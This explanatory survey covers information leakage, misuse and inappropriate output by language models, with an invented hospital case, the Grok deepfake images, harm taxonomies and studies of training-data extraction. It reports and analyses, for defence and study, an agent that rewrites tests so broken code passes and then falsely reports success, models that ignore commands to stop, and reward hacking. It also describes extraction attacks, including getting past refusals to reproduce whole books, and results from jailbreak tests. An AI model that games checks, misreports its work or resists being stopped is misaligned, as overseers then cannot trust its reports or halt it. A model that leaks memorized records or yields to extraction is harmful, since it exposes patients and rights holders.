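# Information leakage, misuse and inappropriate outputs: the main present-day harms of language models and the defences against them

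## Three kinds of harm and the stages of a language model's life

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. A program that does this well enough can answer questions, draft letters and summarise documents. When engineers connect it to other software, it can also search a database or fill in a form. People use language models at work and at school, and consult them when they feel ill. Much current safety work is meant to prevent three kinds of harm from this everyday use: information leakage, misuse and inappropriate output.

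Information leakage is the exposure of private, confidential or protected information through a model or the system around it. For example, a man asks an online shop's chatbot where his parcel is, and the reply contains another customer's home address. This is leakage whether the address was in the model's training data or the shop's software fetched the wrong file and passed it to the model. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in the security non-profit OWASP's list of risks in language-model software, also covers both the model and the application around it. It includes business secrets and passwords as well as health records.

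Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to harm others or break the law. For example, someone might generate forty text messages in the voice of a grandson who has lost his phone and needs money, then send them to pensioners. The sender's intention makes this misuse, even if the model is working as its makers designed it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that over 100 experts helped to produce for governments, also defines "malicious use" by intent. It distinguishes this from "malfunction", in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended.

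Inappropriate output is unsuitable for its recipient or for the people it describes. For example, a ten-year-old might ask for help with homework about a neighbouring country and get a joke that relies on an ethnic stereotype. No information has leaked, and nobody intended harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance from the American standards agency, includes both stereotyping and encouragement to self-harm under dangerous, violent or hateful content. Whether output is appropriate also depends on who reads it. A table of lethal drug doses is ordinary reference material for a hospital pharmacist but dangerous for a teenager in despair.

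One event can involve more than one of these kinds of harm, and official classifications divide harms differently. Survey writers use the three groups for convenience. A 2024 paper on AI safety and the long-term future of civilisation, revised in January 2025, lists all three in one sentence as immediate concerns, in contrast to long-term ones. The sentence ends in "etc.", so the list is open.

Harms that occur with models already in use are usually called "near-term". The term describes timing rather than severity, and a near-term harm can ruin a life. The boundary between near-term and future harms can also shift. NIST's 2024 guidance covered only risks for which evidence already existed. On chemical and biological weapons, NIST cited studies in which language models gave planners little help beyond an ordinary search engine, and said that models might make such weapons easier to access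 "in the future". In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers released new models with added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

### From raw text to a running service

Several organisations may handle a model before the public uses it. Bengio and colleagues divide this process into six stages. The table below differs from their division in two ways. It gives testing its own row, because the decision to release a model depends on it, and it treats integrating a model with other software as part of deployment.

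| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, books, computer code, private records | A cleaned collection of text | The developer's data team, often with contract workers |
| Pre-training | The collection and a great deal of computing power | A base model, which continues whatever text it receives | The developer, sometimes on rented computers |
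| Post-training | The base model, sample answers, people's ratings of answers | An assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests | The developer, or another company that adapts the model |
| Testing | The assistant and trial questions, some of them hostile | Scores, a list of faults, a decision about release | The developer's testers, sometimes with outside experts |
| Deployment | The assistant, filters, databases, a screen to type into | A working service | The organisation that offers the service |
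| Monitoring | Records of use, complaints, feedback | Repairs, updates, closed accounts | The organisation that runs the service |

In practice the rows overlap. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they often return to post-training because of what they learn from monitoring.

An invented case makes the sequence easier to follow. A hospital group wants an assistant for its staff and patients. Real hospitals are doing much the same. In August 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) described an American health system's launch of an assistant inside its patient portal. A month later, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* (Broderick, 2026) reported on a product for healthcare organisations in general. The invented hospital group goes further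 than connecting a model to its records and trains one on them.

To prepare the training data, the hospital's data team exports ten years of clinical notes and runs a program that deletes names, birth dates and addresses. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), most medical models are trained on records processed to make patients harder to identify, but these models can still leak information. The hospital's program misses the headings that one clinic types by hand. Doctors there paste the long history of one patient, Anna Berg, from each note into the next, so it enters the collection eleven times with her name at the top.

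Automatic tools can miss identifying details in a model's output. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a model on 10,000 real inpatient records and used software to search its output for such details. When they read 200 of the outputs by hand, they found 30 details the software had missed.

Almost no hospital can pre-train a model from scratch. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training alone takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months. The hospital therefore downloads an open-weight model that a technology company has already pre-trained on text from the web. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. The hospital's contractor then continues pre-training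 the model on the clinical notes.

The product is still only a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It can plausibly complete a discharge note from the opening lines, but it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Its abilities reflect everything in the training data, and the web contains bank letters, billing notices, fraudulent emails and forum posts about home remedies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* that private and toxic text that gets past data collection ends up in the weights during pre-training, because nothing in the process distinguishes it from the rest.

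Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Nurses write sample answers, then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. They tend to prefer warm, reassuring replies. They also provide examples in which the assistant declines to write scams, but nobody thinks to include an example of a patient who plays down a dangerous symptom.

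The testers ask the assistant 2,000 medical examination questions, and it does well. It refuses when they ask outright for a patient's record and then for a "scam email". The hospital approves the release based on these results. But results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, a weakness that Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap".

To deploy the assistant, the hospital's engineers put it in the staff software and the patient portal and add a filter for abusive language. They start with a small group of doctors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar pilot at a European university hospital, where 28 physicians tried an assistant for a month before the whole hospital received it. 1,028 people then used it over five months. A hospital can learn a good deal from such a pilot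 about how doctors use the assistant, but little about how billing clerks, patients late at night, or criminals will use it.

### Three failures, traced back

A billing clerk started an appointment note in the assistant's window by typing Anna Berg's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic. The assistant completed the note with a paragraph from Berg's real file that mentioned an abortion, which the clerk had no legitimate reason to know about. The leak became visible at deployment, when the clerk read her screen. It began at data collection, with the headings that the program overlooked and the history that doctors had pasted eleven times. Pre-training then stored the passage in the weights, which researchers call memorization. The testers missed the leak because they had asked the assistant for a record instead of giving it the start of one to complete.

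The episode closely follows a real experiment. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of an open-weight model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 American family-practice patients. They then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. When they gave it only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, about 5 percent of the generated text matched the patient's real notes word for word, and the model's statements about sensitive diagnoses were no more accurate than chance. When they gave it the details on an ordinary appointment reminder, the same five that the clerk typed, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least one copied run of 30 or more tokens. In a test group where about half the patients had had an abortion,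 the model was right 98 percent of the time when it wrote that a patient had had one.

These figures come from conditions that favour leakage. The researchers left the names in the notes, chose only patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and tested a base model with no post-training. More than a third of the copied tokens came from stock phrases in note templates, which reveal nothing about any patient. The experiment shows that a few routine details can be enough to draw out a record, but it does not measure how often a finished hospital product would leak one.

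Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether post-training could have removed Berg's paragraph, though they studied clinical guidelines and research abstracts rather than patient notes. They took a medical model that had memorized passages from these sources, trained it further on examination questions, and compared what it reproduced before and after. Of all the passages it reproduced at either time, between half and 87 percent appeared at both, depending on the source and the length of the prompt. The further training did not aim at privacy, but the result suggests that a later stage of training is unlikely to remove memorized text by accident.

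In the second failure, a fraudster who has opened a patient account asks the assistant for a polite letter from the billing department, telling patients that a refund is waiting and that they should confirm their card number through a link. He never uses the word "scam", and the assistant writes the letter. This is phishing, the use of messages to trick people into giving up passwords, card numbers or other sensitive data.

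The fraudulent refund letter is harder to trace to a single stage. The model's ability to write it came from pre-training, but the hospital wants that ability because its billing department sends genuine letters about refunds. Post-training left a gap because the sample refusals covered only openly fraudulent requests. The misuse itself began at deployment, when someone used the model for fraud, and inspecting the training data would not have revealed that person or their purpose. It was discovered only during monitoring, and the first sign came from outside the hospital, when puzzled patients phoned to ask about their refunds. Fraud of this kind often comes to light through its victims, which may partly explain why Bengio and colleagues find that the harm is well documented but systematic figures on its frequency are scarce.

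In the third case, a frightened patient writes that his chest feels tight and his left arm is numb, but that it is probably just nerves. The assistant agrees that anxiety can cause these feelings, suggests slow breathing and advises him to see his doctor next week. The symptoms can mean a heart attack, so the assistant should have told him to call an ambulance. The failure began in post-training, where the nurses gave reassuring answers higher ratings and the samples contained no patient like him. Testing did not reveal it because examination questions state symptoms plainly, without a hopeful explanation.

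The patient does not complain, because the answer calmed him. A nurse finds the fault nine days later while reading a random sample of conversations. If the hospital had relied on complaints, it might never have found out. Yuksel saw a milder form of this problem in the real project, where staff sent in less feedback once the assistant had become routine than they had during the pilot. Yuksel concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

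A failure can be harder to repair when it is discovered several stages after it began. The hospital can add a filter within a day that stops the assistant from completing notes for billing clerks. But Berg's paragraph stays in the weights, and another prompt may bring it out until someone retrains the model or finds a way to remove the passage. If the hospital had meanwhile published its model for other hospitals to download, it could not recall the copies. Developers increasingly place safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. Bengio (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth".

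## How the three kinds are told apart, and what they leave out

Which safeguard needs repair depends on the kind of harm that got past it. After a failure, the hospital's staff have to decide whether to search the training data, close somebody's account or change how the assistant answers. Three questions, asked in order, are one reasonable way to sort incidents into information leakage, misuse and inappropriate output:

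1. Did the model, or the system around it, expose information that someone was entitled to keep back? If so, the incident is information leakage.
2. If not, did a person deliberately use the model to harm others or break the law? If so, it is misuse.
3. If not, was the output itself unfit for its recipient or for the people it describes? If so, it is inappropriate output.

The note about Anna Berg's abortion is information leakage, the fraudster's refund letter is misuse, and the false reassurance about chest pain is an inappropriate output. The grouping leaves out incidents that fit none of these three kinds.

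Stopping at the first yes gives every incident one label, which is enough for counting incidents, but anyone repairing the system should ask all three questions. If a burglar coaxes patients' addresses out of a hospital's assistant, the order of the questions means the incident is labelled leakage. The hospital can respond by removing the assistant's access to the addresses, but the burglar would still have an account and could keep misusing the assistant.

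Applying two words in the test requires judgement. "Entitled" is easy to apply to medical records, which the law protects, and harder to apply to things people merely prefer not to mention. "Deliberately" is difficult to apply because the operator of a service cannot see a user's motive and has to guess it from the wording of the request and the account's other requests.

### Hard cases

A man pastes forty of a stranger's public posts into a model and asks where she grew up. She never named the town, but she complained about the ferry and mentioned the day the schools closed, and the model guesses correctly. Leakage is the better label here, even though no file has leaked, because the man now knows something she had kept to herself. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large set of safety tests, also puts the inference of sensitive personal details under privacy.

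If the man intends to turn up at her home, this is misuse as well as information leakage, and the two need different defences. Deleting her records from the training data would not help, because the model inferred the town from what he pasted in. To protect her privacy, the developer has to train the model to decline such guesses about private individuals, whatever reason the user gives. The operator has to notice that one account keeps asking about the same woman in order to stop him. A wrong guess would reveal nothing about her, but it might lead him to someone else's home.

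The word "entitled" is also hard to apply when a model recites a book word for word. Anyone can buy a published novel, but its publisher may decide who copies it. Leakage covers protected as well as private information, so reciting the novel counts as leakage if it is still in copyright. Published classifications disagree about where copyright belongs. *LLMs for Multi-Modal Knowledge Extraction and Analysis in Intelligence/Safety-Critical Applications* (Israelsen and Sarkar, 2023) puts it under misuse, which the paper defines to include unintended misuse. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts it beside privacy under "data safety".

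Chua and colleagues' classification is more useful to an engineer. A model recites a book chapter or a patient note because the passage is stored in its weights, and the same measures against memorization apply to both. If the user wanted the chapters so they could sell pirated copies, the case also counts as misuse, and the operator can close the account.

The test also gives two results when a rival firm sends a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer was willing to sell each answer, and no single answer contains a secret, but together they can reveal much of what the developer paid to build. If that counts as protected information, this is leakage, and the defence is to reveal less in each answer, for example by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. If the firm broke the law to do this, it is also misuse, and the defence is to cap the number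 of questions and look for accounts whose questions seem automated. Otherwise, studying a competitor's product is ordinary business. Classifications differ here too. Israelsen and Sarkar list model theft among cybersecurity problems, while Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, count stealing information about a model as malicious use.

For a false but harmless statement, the answer to all three questions is no. Suppose a model tells a man waiting for a bus that the local bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1932. Nobody's information is exposed, nobody meant any harm, and the man is no worse off. The test is right to leave this out, but the grouping therefore includes ordinary errors only when they reach someone who could be hurt by acting on them. For example, telling a nurse the wrong dose of a drug is inappropriate output.

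### The Grok images

The hardest case is a sexual image of a real person, made on request. This happened on a large scale in late 2025 and early 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users could digitally undress a child with a picture and a few words. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the original photos were ordinary ones that people had posted online.

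Estimates of the scale differ. The New York Times (2026) conservatively put the number of posts with sexualised imagery of women at 1.8 million, or 41 percent of those it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January, and scaled up the result.

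The same method gave an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. That implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make the total roughly a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" wrongly treats the estimate as a minimum. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group also did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The totals therefore don't show how many of Grok's sexualised images were of real adults who had not consented.

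The test's question about exposed information is too narrow here, because privacy law also governs what others do with a person's likeness. The photos were already public and the naked body is invented, so no hidden fact has come out. Yet most people would say that the woman in the picture has lost some privacy, and regulators treated the case partly as a privacy matter. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the British data protection regulator opened its own investigation.

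Someone who uses a model to make a fake nude image of a classmate and posts it is misusing the model. If they do it as a joke, with no thought of harm, the image is still an inappropriate output for the person it shows. When Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, the duties it set out to examine covered these harms, and included preventing people from seeing illegal intimate images, having regard to breaches of privacy law, and keeping pornography from children.

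X's responses show why misuse and inappropriate outputs need separate defences. On 8 and 9 January, X limited the image feature to paying users, according to Particle.news. This addresses misuse, because paying users are easier to identify, but it does not change which images Grok produces. On 14 January X restricted the feature itself, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images. An effective defence against inappropriate images has to work for every user and in every app that offers Grok.

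The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. Recognising the misuse in those cases required no account monitoring or guessing at motive, because the users had supplied the decisive fact. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that in June, months after Grok's developer xAI had pledged to improve, the platform was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

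By October 2026, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties. It had found that some users could reach pornography without proving their age, and X had since changed its systems. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

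### Other ways of dividing the harms

*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and Li, 2025) groups the risks in a similar way, into privacy leakage, bias and misuse. "Inappropriate output" is a more useful heading than "bias" because it covers both the ethnic joke told to a ten-year-old and the bad advice to the patient with chest pain, while "bias" covers only the joke.

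Most other schemes have more categories. An influential early one, by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind in 2021, has six areas, including misinformation and the effects of automation on work and the environment. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), draws on that scheme and has seven headings. The survey gives misleading information its own heading, which would cover the date of the bridge. It also separates abuse, discrimination, moral questions and controversial opinions, which the three-way grouping combines as inappropriate output. The finer division helps researchers who build tests, because a test for insults will not detect a political slant.

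*Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses four areas: value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse and autonomous AI risks. It places privacy, bias and toxicity under value misalignment because it treats each as a departure from what people want of a model. It places deepfakes under misuse, which covers the person who requests an image like those Grok made but leaves out the separate fault in a model that produces it.

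Shi and colleagues add an area for attacks. A jailbreak, an input written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse, is a way to cause any of the three kinds of harm. Tong and colleagues provide evidence that resistance to attack deserves separate study. They tested 22 models with and without jailbreaks. Models in Meta's Llama family looked safe when asked directly, but under attack their failure rate rose at least several-fold. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks, and in some tests failed less often with jailbreaks than without.

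Lists written for testers and risk managers are longer still. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, defamation and specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance. Each category is narrow enough for a tester to write prompts for it. NIST's guidance also lists twelve risks, but it is written for organisations, so it includes risks that prompts cannot test, such as environmental impact and reliance on outside suppliers.

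The table shows where five schemes put four kinds of problem.

| Scheme | Private information | False statements | Copyright | AI acting against people's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and Sarkar | Safety and privacy | Reliability | Misuse | Cyber-related, as "excessive agency" |
| Deng and colleagues | Own heading | Own heading | No heading | Shares a heading with malicious use |
| Chua and colleagues | Data safety and model safety | Model safety | Data safety | Alignment |
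| Shi and colleagues | Value misalignment | Misuse, if spread on purpose | No heading | Autonomous AI risks |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Outside its scope | Malfunctions | Outside its scope | Malfunctions |

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* differs most from the three-way grouping. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are risks to society as a whole. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The new edition leaves these out because it concentrates on risks that arise in the most capable systems and is meant to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, so their omission is not a judgement of how serious they are. With these harms left out, only misuse clearly belongs in both schemes.

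### What developers worry about

People who write survey papers may group harms differently from people who build products. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, for about an hour each, then surveyed 86 practitioners about the concerns that had come up. Two of the researchers also categorised 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, using the same concerns as labels. An incident could get more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

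| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Data leakage and privacy breaches | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Unreliable results | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |

Developers recognise all three harms, but Gao and colleagues grouped their interview answers differently, into concerns about data, the model's behaviour, and misuse and exploitation. They put leakage through a model's answers under behaviour, with inappropriate output, and private details in training data under data. Half the interviewees also raised unreliable results, which are not among the three harms but account for half the incidents.

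Leakage has one of the highest ratings in the survey but makes up a very small share of the incidents. Developers may be overestimating it, but Gao and colleagues point out that the database records what users notice. A patient whose history appears on a clerk's screen usually never finds out. The ratings are also so close together that their order means little.

The incident shares are a poor guide to language models because the database covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars that ran red lights. Only 38 percent of its incidents involved software that works with language.

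### Harms that all three questions miss

The main objection to the three-way grouping is that it omits two large classes of harm: harm a model causes without anyone asking for it, and harm to society when millions of people use models that work properly.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, to repair a program until it passes its tests. The agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, then reports that the job is done. This is neither leakage nor misuse, since no one's information was exposed and the programmer intended no harm. The false report might count as an inappropriate output under a stretched definition, but a filter that screens text for abuse or dangerous advice would let it through because nothing in its wording is offensive or dangerous. To catch it, someone has to compare the report with a record of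 what the agent did.

*Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (Han, 2024) distinguishes immediate concerns from long-term problems, and misbehaviour by agents now belongs to both. Tong and colleagues already test for reward hacking (earning credit for a task without really doing it) and count it among the fundamentals of safety, alongside privacy and hate speech. Most of the models they tested did well on harmful content but much worse when acting as agents, and some ignored people's commands to stop. Tong and colleagues think this is probably because developers have trained against harmful content for longer. Their tests do not measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

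Gao and colleagues' interviews cannot show whether developers consider such behaviour remote, because the interviewer steered interviewees back to direct technical failures when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence replacing humans.

The test misses harm to society for a different reason: it examines one incident at a time. If a model writes a good essay for a pupil, the essay may be harmless in itself, so a filter would have nothing to block. But if a whole year group hands in such essays until graduation, many of the pupils may never learn to write one themselves. Bengio and colleagues place this kind of loss under risks to human autonomy, and list effects on jobs beside it.

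The best argument for the short list is that each of its three harms points to its own measures. Developers can clean training data to prevent leaks, watch accounts to catch misuse, and train a model on better examples to improve its answers. Gao and colleagues found some sign that developers already work this way. Developers rated how often they repeatedly refined a model on a four-point scale, and their ratings averaged 3.24 when the concern was the model's behaviour and 2.98 when it was misuse. The difference is modest and unlikely to be due to chance. It cannot show whether developers treat leakage and inappropriate output differently, because one survey question covered both.

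The remedies for lost writing skills or lost jobs lie mostly with schools, employers and governments, so a short list meant to guide the people who build and run models can reasonably leave those harms out. Cheating by agents, however, is the developer's problem, and it has its own defence, which is to check what the agent did against what it reported. By the same reasoning, it should be a fourth item on the list.

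## How models memorize and reveal their training data

Anna Berg's paragraph reached the billing clerk's screen because pre-training had stored it in the model's weights. The hospital never intended this, but it follows from how language models are trained. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. After the words "the patient was discharged", a new note might continue with "home", "yesterday" or "against medical advice", but a note in the training data has only one continuation. A model that had memorized the right continuation for every opening in the training data would get a perfect score, so memorizing everything is the ideal solution to the training task, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*.

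Real models fall far short of this ideal. They retain general patterns from most of their training text, such as grammar and the usual order of a discharge note, and store only some passages closely enough to repeat them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a stored passage as a sharp peak in the model's probabilities. At each step, one token has nearly all the probability, like a die loaded to land on three 95 percent of the time.

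The weights don't hold Berg's paragraph as a separate file, and even the people who build a model usually can't say which weights encode a given passage. Researchers therefore look for memorization in the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns.

### The first extraction from a large model

Before 2020, many researchers assumed that large models memorized very little, because these models predicted their training data only slightly better than new text. A model that has memorized its training data should predict it much better. For GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, the prediction error was about 10 percent lower on training text than on new text.

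Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found exceptions to this average. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and looked for passages to which it gave a suspiciously high probability, for example by comparing its estimate with that of another language model. Both models will give a common phrase a high probability, but a passage that is likely only under GPT-2 may have been in its training data. The researchers selected 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that more than 600 were word-for-word copies from the training data. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

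The researchers had selected the most suspicious passages, so the fact that a third of the candidates were copies doesn't mean that a third of GPT-2's output was copied. The result was important because some of the extracted text came from a single web page. Earlier attempts at extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce a memorized passage, had been limited to small models trained under artificial conditions or to cases where researchers already knew something about the secret they wanted to extract. This attack worked on a large model that OpenAI had released publicly, and the researchers didn't need to know in advance what they were looking for.

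### Repetition, size and the length of the prompt

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes a model more likely to reproduce a passage from its training data. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and public training data. They gave a model the beginning of each passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

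Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in their training data, but reproduced those with hundreds of copies far more often. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of extractable passages by about the same amount. Anna Berg's history, with eleven copies, would be near the low end of the range. Removing duplicates would have lowered the risk to her, but models memorized even some passages with very few copies.

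Larger models memorized more. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of training passages that could be extracted by 19 percentage points. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

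Longer prompts also drew out more memorized text. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33 percent of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text to continue, and 65 percent when given 450. A memorized passage can therefore stay hidden until someone supplies enough of the text before it, as Anna Berg's did during the hospital's tests.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data as a whole. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models do not memorize most of their training text. In its experiments, the number of fully memorized sentences grew more between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights than between 2.8 and 12 billion. The paper presents this as a sign that memorization has a ceiling. But the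 first increase in model size is fortyfold and the second only about fourfold, so the second rise would also be smaller if memorization grew with the logarithm of model size.

### How likely a passage is to come out

Most chat services choose each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Whether a memorized passage appears is then a matter of chance, and researchers can calculate that chance. The generation probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

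P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the passage's first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the last token.

Small differences in these probabilities compound over a long passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so it will appear in most answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and will appear about once in 194 answers.

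Repeating a prompt raises the chance of seeing the passage. If the probability on a single try is P, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes four tries for the first passage and about 580 for the second. A tester who tries the second prompt only once will almost certainly not see the passage, although a script can send the prompt 580 times.

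Software can instead always choose the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The second passage would then come out every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable. Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that random choice would often reveal. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One of Meta's early Llama models had a 0.1431 probability, about one in seven, of continuing a passage exactly, yet greedy decoding produced a slightly different version. A test that used greedy decoding and accepted only exact matches would have reported no leak, although by the formula above, 20 random tries would probably have produced the exact text.

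Slightly altered copies matter too, since a copy with one comma changed would still have exposed Anna Berg. Adding the probabilities of two near-copies of the *Gatsby* passage to that of the exact text raised the total from 0.14 to 0.36. The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. Counting near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

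### Whole books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to models train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these defences by trying to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They ran the tests in two phases in August and September 2025.

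In the first phase, the researchers gave a model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue. They moved to the second phase only if the reply contained at least 60 percent of the opening's remaining words in one unbroken run. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers had to overcome those refusals. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or announced the end of the story, or when they reached a limit on the number of requests.

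To measure the result, they used software to find sequences of words that appeared in both the book and the model's text. The software joined sequences separated by only a few words into blocks, then discarded every block with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

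| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter. Even so, its 4.0 percent amounts to about 3,200 words.

Extraction worked unusually well on Harry Potter. Most of the other experiments gave a recall of 10 percent or less, although the researchers had mainly picked books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and two out-of-copyright books. For one romance novel, all four models failed the first phase.

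The scores are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. The scores also don't show everything a model has memorized. The researchers recovered more from GPT-4.1 when they started again at the beginning of each chapter, which meant giving the model more of the book.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025. When they checked in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Developers have since replaced all four models with newer ones, and the study did not measure how much text those would reproduce. A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), tested three models after further training, but these also dated from 2024 and 2025.

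### Why a match does not prove memorization

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that its models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is not valid evidence of memorization. The dispute shows two ways a model can produce the words of a text it never stored.

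One reason a match may not show memorization is that the text is predictable. If an assistant writes "the patient was discharged home in stable condition", the sentence will match thousands of real notes, even if the assistant has never seen any of them. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The disputed figure counted any match of five words, anywhere in the book, and combined the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. In 24 of the study's 243 results, this method gave a coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no single attempt had reproduced more than 20 words in a row from the target excerpt.

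A prompt can also give away the answer. Each prompt in the study contained a detailed summary of the excerpt, with its characters and events in order. The study discounted phrases of five or more words that the summary shared with the book, but a capable model could still rebuild a short phrase from scattered words in the summary.

Cooper's remedy is to run the same test on books published after the model's training, which it cannot have memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not do this, but it did test GPT-4o after further training on invented stories instead of real books. It described the amount of extraction as near zero, although by its own measure the model's output still covered 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

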